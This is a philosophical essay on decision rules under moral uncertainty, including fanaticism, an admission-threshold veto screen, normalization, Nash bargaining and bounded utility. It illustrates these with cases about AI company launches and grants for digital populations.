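Expected choiceworthiness and the worst-case rule both favour the right room, even though the robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the left room higher. The weighted median favours the left room. An option's weighted median is the value with at most half of the credence on higher values and at most half on lower ones. Because utilitarianism has 99% of the credence, the median is always the value it assigns.

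Szabo and colleagues call a group of views dominant if a rule ranks the options the same way for all the views together as for that group alone, but differently for the remaining views. For *k* below one half, a rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever views and options one starts with, one can add a dominant group with a total credence of at most *k*. If this holds for every such *k*, however small, the rule is "Pascalian". They require that a dominant group can be added from every starting point because a low-credence view can sometimes reasonably decide a choice. For example, if two views with equal credence disagree symmetrically, a third view with 1% credence can break the tie.

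Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian, because one can always add a view on which the options differ by enough to outweigh everything else. The worst-case rule is Pascalian too. If one adds a view on which every option is worse than on any other view, every option's lowest value will come from that view. The rule ignores credences, so this happens however improbable the view is.

The median isn't fanatical for any *k*. Suppose someone starts with a single view and adds others with a total credence below one half. The original view still has more than half the credence, so the median for every option stays the same.

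A trimmed average is a compromise that discards the most extreme values at each end, up to a share *k* of the credence, and averages the rest. It prevents a group of views from dominating in this systematic way if the group's credence is at most *k*, but not if it is higher. If the directors in the rushed launch example trimmed 10% of the credence from each end, they would wait. If they trimmed only 1%, the view with 5% credence would still count and they would launch.

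Szabo and colleagues admit that the median has a drawback: when one view has more than half of the credence, the other views have no effect on the result, however high their stakes. They suspect that a moderate amount of trimming would be better.

Their theorems cover rules that rank all the options, so they don't apply directly to a screen, which only passes or rejects each option. But the worst-case rule shows that a view can dominate for reasons other than high stakes. In the robot's case, if the right room is the baseline and the threshold is 1%, the deontological view alone makes the screen reject the left room.

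### The defence in four steps

The argument below reconstructs the defence of the screen from these separate pieces. Karnofsky wanted to limit the weight of uncertain arguments, but he was writing about charities and didn't propose a veto. Szabo and colleagues show that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical, but they recommend medians and trimmed averages. Applied to a screen for decisions about AI, the argument is:

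1. If a rule multiplies credence by stakes, any view with credence above zero can decide the outcome if its stakes are large enough.
2. The screen uses only the direction of each verdict, meaning whether the option is better or worse than the baseline.
3. Multiplying the stakes on a view doesn't change the direction of its verdicts.
4. So a view doesn't gain influence over the screen when its stakes are higher.

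MacAskill is working on a different approach, which changes the theory of value. In an interview with Wiblin, he discusses a "saturation view", partly as an answer to fanaticism. On this view, diversity is valuable in its own right. A robustness screen, by contrast, is meant to work even for people who keep some credence in views with unlimited stakes.

If we multiply credence by stakes, a view can decide the outcome in this way only if the views share a common scale, choiceworthiness has no upper limit under that view, and no rival view has similarly vast stakes on the other side.

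Multiplying stakes leaves verdicts unchanged in what Baker calls an amplification, a version of a moral view with the same verdicts and explanations in which everything matters more by some factor. Baker argues that we can't know that every extreme amplification is false, because we judge moral views mainly by their verdicts and explanations, and these are identical. This is a serious problem for expected choiceworthiness. If a person gives one in a million of her credence in a view to a version with stakes a trillion times higher, the expected stakes become about a million times higher. The screen treats all the versions alike because they favour the same options. They should also count as one view when she applies the threshold. Otherwise, she could divide a view with 5% credence into ten versions with 0.5% each, and the screen would ignore all of them.

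Arguments about AI, however, often raise the value of one outcome while leaving everything else the same. Suppose the possible population in the digital-population grant were 10^16 instead of 10^40. If digital lives count, the grant would be worth 10^-15 × 10^16 = 10 lives, which is worse than saving 20 for certain. If the estimated population were ten times larger, at 10^17, the grant would be worth 100 lives and would be the better option.

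Increasing the size of one outcome can also create an objection to a policy. Imagine a policy that saves 20 lives but has a 10^-15 chance of preventing 10^16 happy digital lives from existing. On the view that these lives count, the expected loss is 10 lives, so the policy is better than doing nothing. If the number of digital lives is 10^17, the expected loss is 100 and the screen rejects the policy. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, because a view gains no influence when all its stakes rise together but can gain influence when one outcome becomes larger relative to the others. The screen doesn't multiply credence by stakes across moral views, but applying it still requires multiplying probability by value within each view.

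A view with low credence may already have a great deal of influence, even when higher stakes add no more. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which he should lie, and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on the absolutist view, it has lower expected choiceworthiness than not lying, however little credence he has in that view.

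One of their suggestions is to treat the absolutist view as a bare ranking that doesn't measure how much worse one option is than another. They would then combine the views with the Borda rule, which scores an option by its place in each ranking. The screen also uses only rankings, so infinite wrongness has no special effect on it. But Doug's 1% credence meets the threshold, and the absolutist view ranks lying below the baseline of not lying. The screen therefore rules out lying, the same result that made expected choiceworthiness look absurd.

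### The rushed launch under the screen

In the rushed launch, the baseline is to wait. The directors have 95% of their credence in views on which launching early loses 100 lives, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 100 = 95 lives. They have the other 5% in a view on which launching early gains lives. The expected gain equals the expected loss when the gain on that view is 95 / 0.05 = 1,900 lives. If the directors maximize expected choiceworthiness, they should launch whenever the gain is larger than that. The screen rejects the launch however large the gain is, as long as at least one of their other views meets the threshold.

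| Gain in lives on the 5% view | Expected choiceworthiness of launching | Choice by expected choiceworthiness | Choice under the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −45 | Wait | Wait |
| 1,900 | 0 | Either | Wait |
| 2,000 | 5 | Launch | Wait |
| 10,000 | 405 | Launch | Wait |
| 10^30 | About 5 × 10^28 | Launch | Wait |

If 10^30 lives are at stake, the screen seems to protect the directors from a view that would otherwise outweigh all their other views. It is harder to defend if only 10,000 lives are at stake. A medical programme, for example, might cause 100 deaths and have a 1 in 20 chance of saving 10,000 people. People might object to it because of who would die, but weighing the two numbers wouldn't be fanatical. Someone can reject fanaticism and still think that a 5% credence should affect the decision when the possible gain is large.

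Robert Wiblin raised a similar worry in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. In his example, people believe the solar system is all that exists. A charity that promotes space settlement gets 5 out of 5 for potential impact but loses overall to a charity with no expected effect on settlement. Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The universe is about 10^22 times larger than anyone thought, but the space charity already has the maximum score, so it still loses by about the same margin. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes than sequence thinkers, but that their mistakes fall mainly in the cases where the most is at stake.

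Karnofsky replied that keeping the original decision might be quite rational, even for someone who maximizes expected value. This is plausible if the case for the space charity rests on speculative estimates that could easily be wrong, but less so if the only doubt is moral. A person with 5% credence that future lives matter as much as present ones has no obvious reason to lower that credence when she learns that there are more stars than she thought.

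Another commenter, the philosopher Nick Beckstead, compares trivial considerations, such as rudeness and company policy, with the possibility that an action causes a nuclear meltdown. He thinks an uncertain but very important perspective should be able to outweigh the others. The screen would give the result he wants if acting might cause the meltdown, because an objection on one view is enough to reject an action. But suppose acting would prevent a meltdown, and the action was worse than the baseline on a view on which only politeness matters. If that view met the threshold, the screen would reject the action.

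So in the rushed launch case, the view with 5% credence still has some influence. If launching early were a disaster on that view, the screen would reject it, even if it were better on every other view. But the view can't justify an option that is worse than the baseline on another admitted view.

All of this assumes that waiting is the baseline. If the company has already announced an early release date, its directors might treat keeping that date as the baseline and ask whether they may delay. Delay loses 10^30 lives on the view with 5% credence, so the screen would reject the delay and the early launch would go ahead.

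There are reasons to be stricter about the launch than about waiting. Karnofsky thinks that the more harmful an action is, the more robust the case for its benefits should be, and that a large estimate of those benefits is not enough. The launch would lead to 100 deaths on nearly all the directors' views, while its benefit depends on only one of them. Szabo and colleagues also argue that people are unlikely to accept AI systems that ignore widely supported moral views. A company that sacrificed members of the public for an unpopular moral view would probably meet similar resistance. These are reasons to require stronger evidence or wider agreement before launching, but they don't show that the size of the benefit should never matter.

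### Rescaling moral views

Several methods try to limit the influence of stakes without giving every view a veto. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of different moral views. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) instead rescales each view's choiceworthiness scores before adding them up. The aim is "equal say", meaning that views with equal credence should have equal influence.

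Equalizing the difference between the best and worst options on each view can still let a view with very low credence decide what someone should do. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose highest value is ten billion happy lives and whose lowest is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is among the worst options. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equalizing the ranges makes the lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so this method implies that she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in 100 million.

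MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to equalize variance, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average. Variance depends on all the options, not just the best and worst. The directors in the rushed launch have only two options, so if they equalize variance within that decision, the gap between launching and waiting becomes the same size on every view. They then follow the side with more credence and wait, whether the gain is 2,000 lives or 10^30.

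Baker objects that normalization ignores real differences in how much is at stake. He imagines someone who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism. Dudeism is a self-styled religion, based on a film character, that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend far more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling and drinking cocktails, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

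The screen does even worse here than normalization, which at least leaves the two views evenly matched. If the baseline is an evening of bowling, giving the money away is worse according to Dudeism, so the screen rejects the donation.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* contains a partial answer to Baker. A "narrow" method gives all views equal variance within each decision, while a "broad" method equalizes their variance across all the decisions a person might face. Under the broad method, some decisions can still matter much more than others on a given view. In the rushed launch, the view with 5% credence would win if, after rescaling, its gain from launching were more than 19 times the loss on the directors' other views. But if nearly every decision is important on Singer's view, because spare money could always save someone, the broad method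 still removes much of the difference that Baker thinks should count.

The broad method is also hard to use, because a person has to know roughly how an option compares with all the options she might ever face. The narrow method is easier to use, but its preferences can be cyclic. When a person faces each pair of options separately, it can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Rescaling doesn't remove every advantage of exaggeration. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no method of this kind is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one view dictate the result. Rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying all of a view's values by a million, but misreporting their relative sizes can still give the view more influence.

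Many methods that avoid comparing stakes across moral views can recommend bad sequences of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the rule of following the view in which one has most credence can recommend a series of choices with lower expected value than the opposite series, according to every view in which one has any credence. The same problem affects the Borda rule and variance normalization.

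The screen can also reject two policies that together would be better on every admitted view. Suppose an AI company considers two policies one after the other, and its directors have two admitted moral views. The first policy is better than the baseline by 100 on one view and worse by 1 on the other. The second policy has the same effects with the views reversed. The screen rejects both policies, although adopting both would be better by 99 on each view. The directors could avoid this by assessing the two policies together, but only if they knew about the second policy when they decided on the first.

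## How fanatical views can still decide the outcome of a screen

### Vetoes from improbable views

In the prohibition case, a funder wants to make a grant that saves an expected 80 lives, but she has a one-in-a-million credence in a view on which making it would be a terrible wrong. If she compares the grant with doing nothing and counts every view she gives any credence, that view alone blocks it.

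The screen would block the grant even if making it were only slightly rude on that view, rather than as bad as 10^50 deaths. This gives the view more power than it has under expected choiceworthiness, where the funder should make the grant unless the wrong is as bad as about 80 million deaths. A one in a million chance of 80 million deaths cancels out an expected gain of 80 lives.

A rival view also cannot cancel a veto, although it could under expected choiceworthiness. If making the grant is worse than doing nothing on one view, the grant fails the screen, however bad withholding it is on another.

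MacAskill and colleagues think that, for any option, a real person should have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong. If so, every option except the baseline fails the screen, and she is always left with the baseline. She can't reasonably avoid this by giving all such views zero credence, because we can imagine evidence for them.

The obvious fix is an admission threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the funder doesn't count the view that prohibits the grant, so the grant passes.

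A threshold of 1% does not help Doug, who has exactly 1% credence in the absolutist view that he must never lie, even to save ten lives. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a solution for someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness. The lie looks infinitely bad if we assume that saving a life matters equally on utilitarianism and absolutism. But we could instead assume that lying matters equally on both, in which case saving a life matters infinitely more on utilitarianism. Doug should be unsure which assumption is right. On their figures, he should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on the second assumption is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This solution doesn't help with the screen, because lying is worse than not lying on the absolutist view under either assumption.

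### The threshold as a way of discounting views

Once the funder has a threshold, she no longer needs the veto rule to protect her from the prohibition. She could leave out every view below 1%, maximize expected choiceworthiness on the rest, and still make the grant. Similarly, if the directors considering the acausal policy leave out the view they give 0.1% credence, expected choiceworthiness favours saving 20 lives over saving 19. The rest of the screen only adds protection against views that meet the threshold, such as the 5% view in the rushed launch.

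A threshold on credence is a form of small-probability discounting. It ignores moral views that are unlikely to be true, while other forms ignore unlikely outcomes or small changes in probability. So someone who prefers the screen because she thinks it is irrational to ignore small probabilities still has to ignore some of them to make the screen usable.

The threshold also makes the screen very sensitive to small changes in credence around 1%. A view with 0.99% credence has no influence, while one with 1.01% can block any option. Credence above the threshold adds no further influence, so an objection from a view with 1% credence is as decisive as one from a view with 60%.

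Some views below the threshold seem to deserve some weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is almost certain of consequentialism but is reluctant to kill one person for a good that is only somewhat greater, because she still has a small credence in a moral constraint against killing. They think her reluctance is arguably appropriate. If her credence in the constraint is 0.5%, a 1% threshold would exclude it.

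A person might also spread her credence evenly over 150 views. Each would have less than 0.7%, so none would meet the threshold and every option would pass. She could fix this by adding up her credence in all the views on which an option is worse than the baseline, and rejecting the option if the total reaches 1%. This would also stop her from dismissing a view by splitting it into smaller ones. But ten unrelated views with 0.1% credence each could then block an option for ten different reasons, even if it was better on all her other views. She could raise the threshold to avoid that, but at 50% she would be using majority rule, and no view with low credence would have a veto.

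### Expected value within a view

The digital-population grant passes for a different reason. The funder has 10% credence in the view that digital lives count, well above the threshold. On that view, the grant is worth 10^-15 × 10^40 = 10^25 lives, and it does no harm on her other views.

The figure of 10^25 lives comes from multiplying a tiny probability by a vast population, which is the reasoning the screen was supposed to control. But the multiplication happens within a single moral view, and the screen uses only the result. On this view, the grant would beat doing nothing even if the population were small, because it has no downside, though the population's size matters when the alternative is to save 20 lives or when the view counts against an option.

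Objections are the more worrying case. With 10^40 digital lives at stake, the screen rejects a malaria programme that saves 20 people if it lowers the chance that those lives will exist by more than 2 × 10^-39. Nobody could rule out an effect that small, in either direction, for any policy. The screen might reject the programme one day and accept it the next because a guess about the distant future changed.

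The facts behind the calculation don't have to be likely, either. In a footnote about the physics behind his positronium example, Wilkinson cites an argument that the universe probably doesn't have the structure the proposal requires. He replies that it might, and that this possibility is enough for his purposes.

An admission threshold can't exclude such possibilities, because it applies to moral views, not facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who thinks that species doesn't matter in itself but is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. She has read that about 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are sentient. The expected number of sentient insects is then 10^13, over a thousand times the number of humans, so she devotes almost all her time and money to relieving their suffering.

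Heiyau's doubt is factual, and the moral view behind her choice easily meets the threshold. If she had instead been sure that insects were sentient but had only a one in a million credence in the view that their suffering matters, the threshold would have excluded that view. This is awkward for anyone who accepts the argument, made with Sophie and the chickens, that people shouldn't have to find out whether a doubt is factual or moral before they can decide.

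One repair is to require every view to use a decision rule that tiny probabilities can't dominate. For example, if the view that digital lives count ignored any change in probability smaller than one in a billion, the digital-population grant would have no value under that view. Alternatively, the view could cap how choiceworthy an option can be.

But this replaces the original view with a different one, as Baker points out about limits. Total utilitarianism with a limit on choiceworthiness is a rival to the version without one, and someone unsure about ethics will have some credence in both. If the funder divides her 10% equally between the two versions, each has 5% and both meet the threshold. On the version without a limit, the grant is still better than saving 20 lives. To leave that version out, she needs a reason to think it is false, and disliking what it implies about tiny probabilities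 may not be enough.

The screen has an advantage over methods that need more information. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to assume that every moral view handles factual uncertainty by maximizing expected utility. They admit that some views don't, such as those that judge an option by its worst possible outcome, and that they don't know how to include them. The screen can include these views because it only uses whether an option is better or worse than the baseline on each view. The funder can therefore consult both cautious and fanatical versions of the same view, but the two versions will often disagree about which option is better.

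### The choice of baseline

If the baseline is doing nothing, saving 20 lives also passes the screen, because it is better than doing nothing on every view. The funder must then choose between two acceptable options. If she uses expected choiceworthiness, she will choose the digital-population grant, with its 10^24 lives against 20, just as she would have without the screen.

She could avoid this by comparing each option with its best alternative. The grant then fails on the views that don't count digital lives, and saving 20 lives fails on the view that does. If she responds by doing nothing, 20 people die whom she could have saved. That is worse than saving them, according to every view she has credence in.

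If the baseline is easy to beat, the tiebreak decides the outcome, and if it is hard to beat, nothing passes. The funder could use one of the two options as the baseline for both, but this would decide the question in advance. An option is never worse than itself, so the one she chose would pass and the other would fail.

The table shows how the first four decisions turn out with a threshold of 1%, counting only the views described in each case.

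| Decision | Baseline is doing nothing | Baseline is the best alternative | Effect of removing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Both options pass | Only the grant passes | None |
| Digital-population grant | Both options pass | Neither option passes | None |
| Acausal policy | Both policies pass | Only the policy that saves 20 lives passes | Neither policy passes against the other |
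| Prohibition | The grant passes | The grant passes | The grant fails |

Bargaining theory, which studies how people with different interests might reach an agreement, faces the same difficulty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral uncertainty by treating moral views as the parties to a negotiation. An option is a contender only if no view ranks it below the "disagreement point", which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. This point plays the same role as the screen's baseline. But moral views don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

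Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point and find none uniquely compelling. It could be doing nothing, or whichever option is best apart from moral considerations. It could also be the worst available result on each view, in which case every option passes.

Another candidate is a lottery that selects the best option on each view with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that view. In the digital-population case, this means a 10% chance of making the grant and a 90% chance of saving 20 lives. On the view that digital lives count, the lottery is worth about 10^24 lives, so saving 20 for certain is much worse and fails the screen. On the other views, the lottery is worth 18 lives, so the grant is worse and also fails.

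### Tiebreaks

If the funder keeps "do nothing" as her baseline, she needs a tiebreak that doesn't return the decision to the view with the highest stakes. Limiting an expected-value tiebreak to admitted views would be enough for the acausal policy but not for the digital-population grant.

Admitting more cautious views alongside the fanatical ones wouldn't be enough either. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that value has an upper limit. She would rather have 10 billion units of value if there is no limit than 50,000 units if there is one. But if there is no limit and she maximizes expected value, even a minuscule chance of infinite value is better than the 10 billion units. By transitivity, she should also prefer that minuscule chance to the 50,000 units.

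A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objected that we can't count value the way we count apples. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only some cases where a good on one view is clearly better than a good on another. That still requires comparisons across views, so a tiebreak that avoids them would block the argument.

Majority rule is the simplest. Saving 20 lives beats the digital-population grant by 90% of the funder's credence to 10%, and beats the alternative acausal policy by 99.9% to 0.1%. These results are attractive, but majority rule also ignores stakes when no fanatical view is involved. Suppose two options both pass the screen. The first saves 21 lives on every view. The second saves 20 on views with 51% of the credence and 10,000 on the rest. Majority rule selects the first, which saves nearly 4,900 fewer lives in expectation.

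With three or more options, majority rule may not select any of them. For example, three views might have equal credence, with the first ranking the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the credence then favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, so every option loses to another.

A satisficing tiebreak instead looks for an option that is good enough on every admitted view. If "good enough" means saving at least 10 lives, saving 20 qualifies. The digital-population grant doesn't, because it saves nobody on most of the funder's views, however many it saves on the other one. But if "good enough" means achieving at least half of what is possible on each view, neither option qualifies. The grant still saves nobody on most views, and 20 lives are a negligible fraction of the 10^25 possible on the other.

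A fixed number is therefore safer, but someone has to choose it, and a poor option can still meet it. In the ordinary grant case, saving 20 lives and saving an expected 80 both meet the 10-life standard, so the funder needs another rule for preferring the expected 80.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine the Nash solution, a rule from bargaining theory that takes account of the size of gains within each view but doesn't need a common scale for comparing them across views. For each option, the agent works out the gain over the baseline on each view, raises it to the power of her credence in that view, and multiplies the results. She then picks the option with the highest product. If every gain on one view became a million times larger, the products for all options would grow in the same proportion, so her choice would stay the same.

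For saving 20 lives, the product is 20^0.1 × 20^0.9 = 20. For the digital-population grant, it is (10^25)^0.1 × 0^0.9 = 0, so the funder should save the 20 lives. If she can divide the money, and each option's benefits are proportional to what she spends on it, the rule implies that she should spend about 10% on the grant and 90% on saving lives. These shares match her credences and would stay almost the same if the digital population were a trillion times larger. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that dividing donations in proportion to credence is intuitively attractive in many cases, and that some philanthropists already do something like it.

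The Nash solution protects her less well if she can't divide the money. Suppose the grant also saved one life for certain on all her views. The grant's Nash product would be about (10^25)^0.1 × 1^0.9, or roughly 316, so it would beat saving 20 lives. A vast number on a view with 10% credence would again determine her choice. If she could divide the money, the grant's share would rise only slightly, to about 10.5%.

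The result can also depend on the baseline, or disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a view with 1% credence decides the outcome for some baselines. Suppose one option saves 1,001 lives on a view with 99% credence and 1 life on a view with 1% credence, while another saves 1,000 and 2 respectively. The second option has the higher product of gains. Choosing it seems a reasonable concession to the less credible view, since it saves only one fewer life on the other. But if the baseline were 1,000 lives better on the view with 99% credence, the second option would gain nothing on that view and the first would win.

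Another drawback of the Nash solution is that it can give different answers depending on whether an agent considers her decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She has equal credence in two views that disagree about both choices. On one view the donation matters much more, and on the other the killing does. Under the Nash solution, she should toss a coin for each choice if she considers them separately. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk, so that each view decides the choice to which it gives more weight.

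In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

### Reasons for leaving a view out

With all these methods, the agent must still decide which views to consult. In the acausal policy case, a threshold of 1% excludes the high-stakes view, while a threshold of 0.1% or less includes it. If the directors compare each policy with doing nothing and break ties by expected choiceworthiness on the included views, they save 20 lives with the 1% threshold and 19 with the lower one. If they instead compare the policies with each other, only the policy that saves 20 passes with the 1% threshold, and neither passes with the lower one.

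The choice of 1% is hard to justify. Szabo and colleagues, whose trimmed average requires a similar choice, decline to say where low credence begins. The directors might want a lower threshold for views with higher stakes, since ignoring those by mistake would be more serious. But they would then be trading credence against stakes again, and a view could be admitted because its stakes were vast.

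A more principled reason to leave out a view would be that the agent knows it is false. Baker discusses knowledge-first decision theory, on which people may ignore a possibility they know is false, even if they have some credence in it. For example, Pascal plausibly knows that the mugger doesn't have magical powers, so he can keep his wallet.

Knowing that something is false is different from giving it a low credence. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has a credence of one in a million that she will win, but many philosophers deny that she knows she will lose. Similarly, the funder might have a credence of one in a million in the prohibition without knowing that it is false.

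Baker argues that there are moral views with very high stakes that we don't know to be false. One is absolutism, which Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended on some readings of their work. Another is longtermism, the view that many present choices have extremely high stakes because of their effects on future people. Similarly, the acausal policy relies on evidential decision theory, which also has serious defenders, so the directors probably don't know that the high-stakes view is false. If they excluded only views that they knew to be false, they would have to consult it, whereas a 1% threshold would exclude it.

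Amplified views, which differ from the original only in how much everything matters, are even harder to exclude in this way. Baker adds that an amplified view and the original are about equally simple and general, and fit equally well with what else we know. By contrast, the claim that the mugger has magical powers fits our background knowledge much less well than the claim that he is lying. With amplified views, we have little to go on except intuition, and intuition doesn't rule them all out. For example, perhaps morality is about acting in ways that we can justify to each person, and doing so is incredibly important.

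Baker also has an argument about margins for error, based on an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose someone glances at a hall that contains exactly 50 people and judges that it contains at least 50. She is right, but she could easily have made the same judgement if there had been 49, so she doesn't know it. Now suppose that an amplified view counts as fanatical if it multiplies the original stakes by at least a billion. Someone who rejects as fanatical a version that multiplies them by exactly a billion could easily have rejected one with slightly lower stakes for the same reason, and she would have been mistaken. So she doesn't know that the first version is false.

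This argument works only for versions close to the boundary, so people might still be able to know that far more extreme versions are false. For those versions, Baker has to rely on the point that amplified views share their verdicts and explanations with the original view.

Amplifying a view's stakes doesn't change which options pass the screen, but it does give the view more weight in an expected-value tiebreak. The admission threshold can't exclude the amplified versions, because it has to count all versions of a view together. The agent would have to treat the versions as one view when deciding whether to admit them and as many views when breaking ties.

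MacAskill and colleagues agree that every amplification is a distinct theory, and think we should divide our credence among them by the ordinary methods of ethics. They consider someone who has always given extra weight to the people close to her but comes to suspect that everyone matters equally. She would be oddly incoherent if she put her credence in a version of this new view on which strangers matter a million times more than she used to think, because less drastic versions fit her reasons better.

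This is a good reason to give extreme amplifications less credence, but the credence also has to fall faster than the stakes rise. Suppose she divides her credence in a view, giving half to the original, a quarter to a version with twice the stakes, an eighth to a version with four times the stakes, and so on. Each version adds the same amount to the expected stakes, so the total has no limit. She wouldn't need to settle these credences with majority rule or the Nash solution, because neither gives amplified versions extra weight for their higher stakes.

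## Bounded utility as an alternative

Amplified views can dominate a decision because there is no limit to how much one outcome can count. With bounded utility, the agent still multiplies stakes by probability and adds up the results, but no outcome can count for more than a fixed amount. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) calls this the orthodox reply to fanaticism, although Barrett thinks it fails.

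### The formula

Baker illustrates the idea with the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh. Its graph is S-shaped, nearly straight around zero, and flattens out towards 1 on one side and −1 on the other. In general form, the utility of an outcome with choiceworthiness x is

U(x) = B × tanh(x/B),

where B is the limit. Baker sets B at 100. An outcome worth 10 then has a utility of 9.97, so small amounts hardly change. An outcome worth 100 has a utility of about 76, one worth 300 has 99.5, and one worth a million has 100 to any reasonable number of decimal places. Losses follow the same curve downwards, towards −100.

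In Baker's example, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate view and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| Option | Choiceworthiness on the moderate view | Choiceworthiness on the fanatical view | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | About 10 | About 9.97 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 | About 5 |

Without a limit, the fanatical view raises the second option's total by 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10, so that option wins. With the limit, it adds only 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001, so the first option wins, and it would still win if the million were a trillion or infinite.

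A view with credence p can add or subtract at most p × B, where B is the limit. If two views both reach the limit, the one with more credence outweighs the other. The rival view, on which withholding the grant is as bad as 10^54 deaths, outweighed the prohibition under expected choiceworthiness. With a limit of 10^12 lives, the prohibition outweighs the rival view because the funder's credence in the prohibition is 1,000 times higher.

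The limit also keeps the expected total finite for a series of amplified views in which the stakes double as the credence halves. If the original version has 20 lives at stake, then without a limit every version adds 10 lives to the expected total. With a limit of 10^12 lives, the amount each version adds shrinks quickly after about the thirty-sixth, and the total comes to about 370 lives.

### Where to put the limit

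An agent could claim that value itself has a limit, that every acceptable moral view has one, or only that her own utility does.

A limit on value is the hardest of these to believe. It implies that once enough people have good lives, one more good life adds almost nothing. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who objects that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that their well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Monton's own solution, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The objection seems even stronger for suffering. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate. They also point out that giving priority to the worst off, or giving weight to equality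 as well as welfare, doesn't by itself put a limit on value.

Someone might instead require every moral view to have a limit on choiceworthiness. As with the screen, though, the agent will still have some credence in total utilitarianism without a limit. Baker considers an argument for excluding that version. A moral view's measure of choiceworthiness may be a claim about which utility function it would be fitting to adopt. If so, and if rational people must have bounded utility functions, as some decision theorists argue, then no acceptable moral view is unbounded.

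Baker has two replies. First, someone who accepts this link and takes total utilitarianism seriously can't be sure that rational utility functions are bounded, because total utilitarianism, if true, would be a counterexample. Second, it seems perfectly rational to value each happy day as much as the last and to be risk-neutral about happy days, and a person who does so has an unbounded utility function.

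Even if every moral view had a limit on how much can be at stake, the limits could differ. If we multiply all the stakes of a bounded view by a trillion, the amplified view is still bounded, but its limit is a trillion times higher. We could stop amplified views from dominating only if all views had the same limit, and it is hard to see why rival moral theories would.

Baker's formula avoids this by applying a single utility function to every view. The agent can accept that each life is as valuable as the last but still refuse to take ever greater risks for more value. Baker considers this a plausible response to fanaticism. However, someone unsure about ethics will probably also be unsure whether so much caution is appropriate, and if she gives any credence to maximizing expected choiceworthiness without a limit, the vast stakes could dominate her decision again. Barrett leaves open whether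 separating utility from value answers the charge of arbitrariness or only moves the problem elsewhere.

### Large differences that stop mattering

In another of Baker's examples, an agent has 49% credence in a view on which the first option is worth 100,000 and the second is worth nothing. She has 51% credence in a view on which the second is worth 10,000 and the first is worth nothing. The expected choiceworthiness is 49,000 for the first option and 5,100 for the second. But if B is 100, 100,000 and 10,000 both have a utility of almost exactly 100. The expected utilities are then about 49 and 51, so she should choose the second option.

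A higher limit would reverse this verdict, but as Baker says, it wouldn't solve the general problem. If B is 10^12 lives, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives on Earth and his 10^52 digital lives have practically the same utility.

Barrett's main objection is a case he calls Likely Utopia. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Funding the research seems clearly better. Yet if utility is bounded, the donor should save the 1,000 if doing so would bring the world's total value close enough to the limit. With Baker's function, and no other value in the world, this happens only if the limit B is below about 700 lives. But a higher limit leads to the same problem with larger numbers. If B is 10^12, the donor should prefer saving 1.5 trillion lives for certain to a 90% chance of 10^27.

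Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives a person 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10^80 years of happy life on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper bound on utility, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

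People who refuse to pay Pascal's mugger usually object that the chance of receiving the reward is too small. A bound on utility lowers the value of a huge reward whatever its probability, so it also affects choices in which the chance of success is 50% or 90%.

### Vast suffering

An agent needs a lower limit on utility to resist threats as well as promises, and this limit makes her risk-seeking about very bad outcomes. When her utility is near the limit, further losses barely reduce it, so she would take a small chance of avoiding the losses altogether even if the gamble will probably make things far worse.

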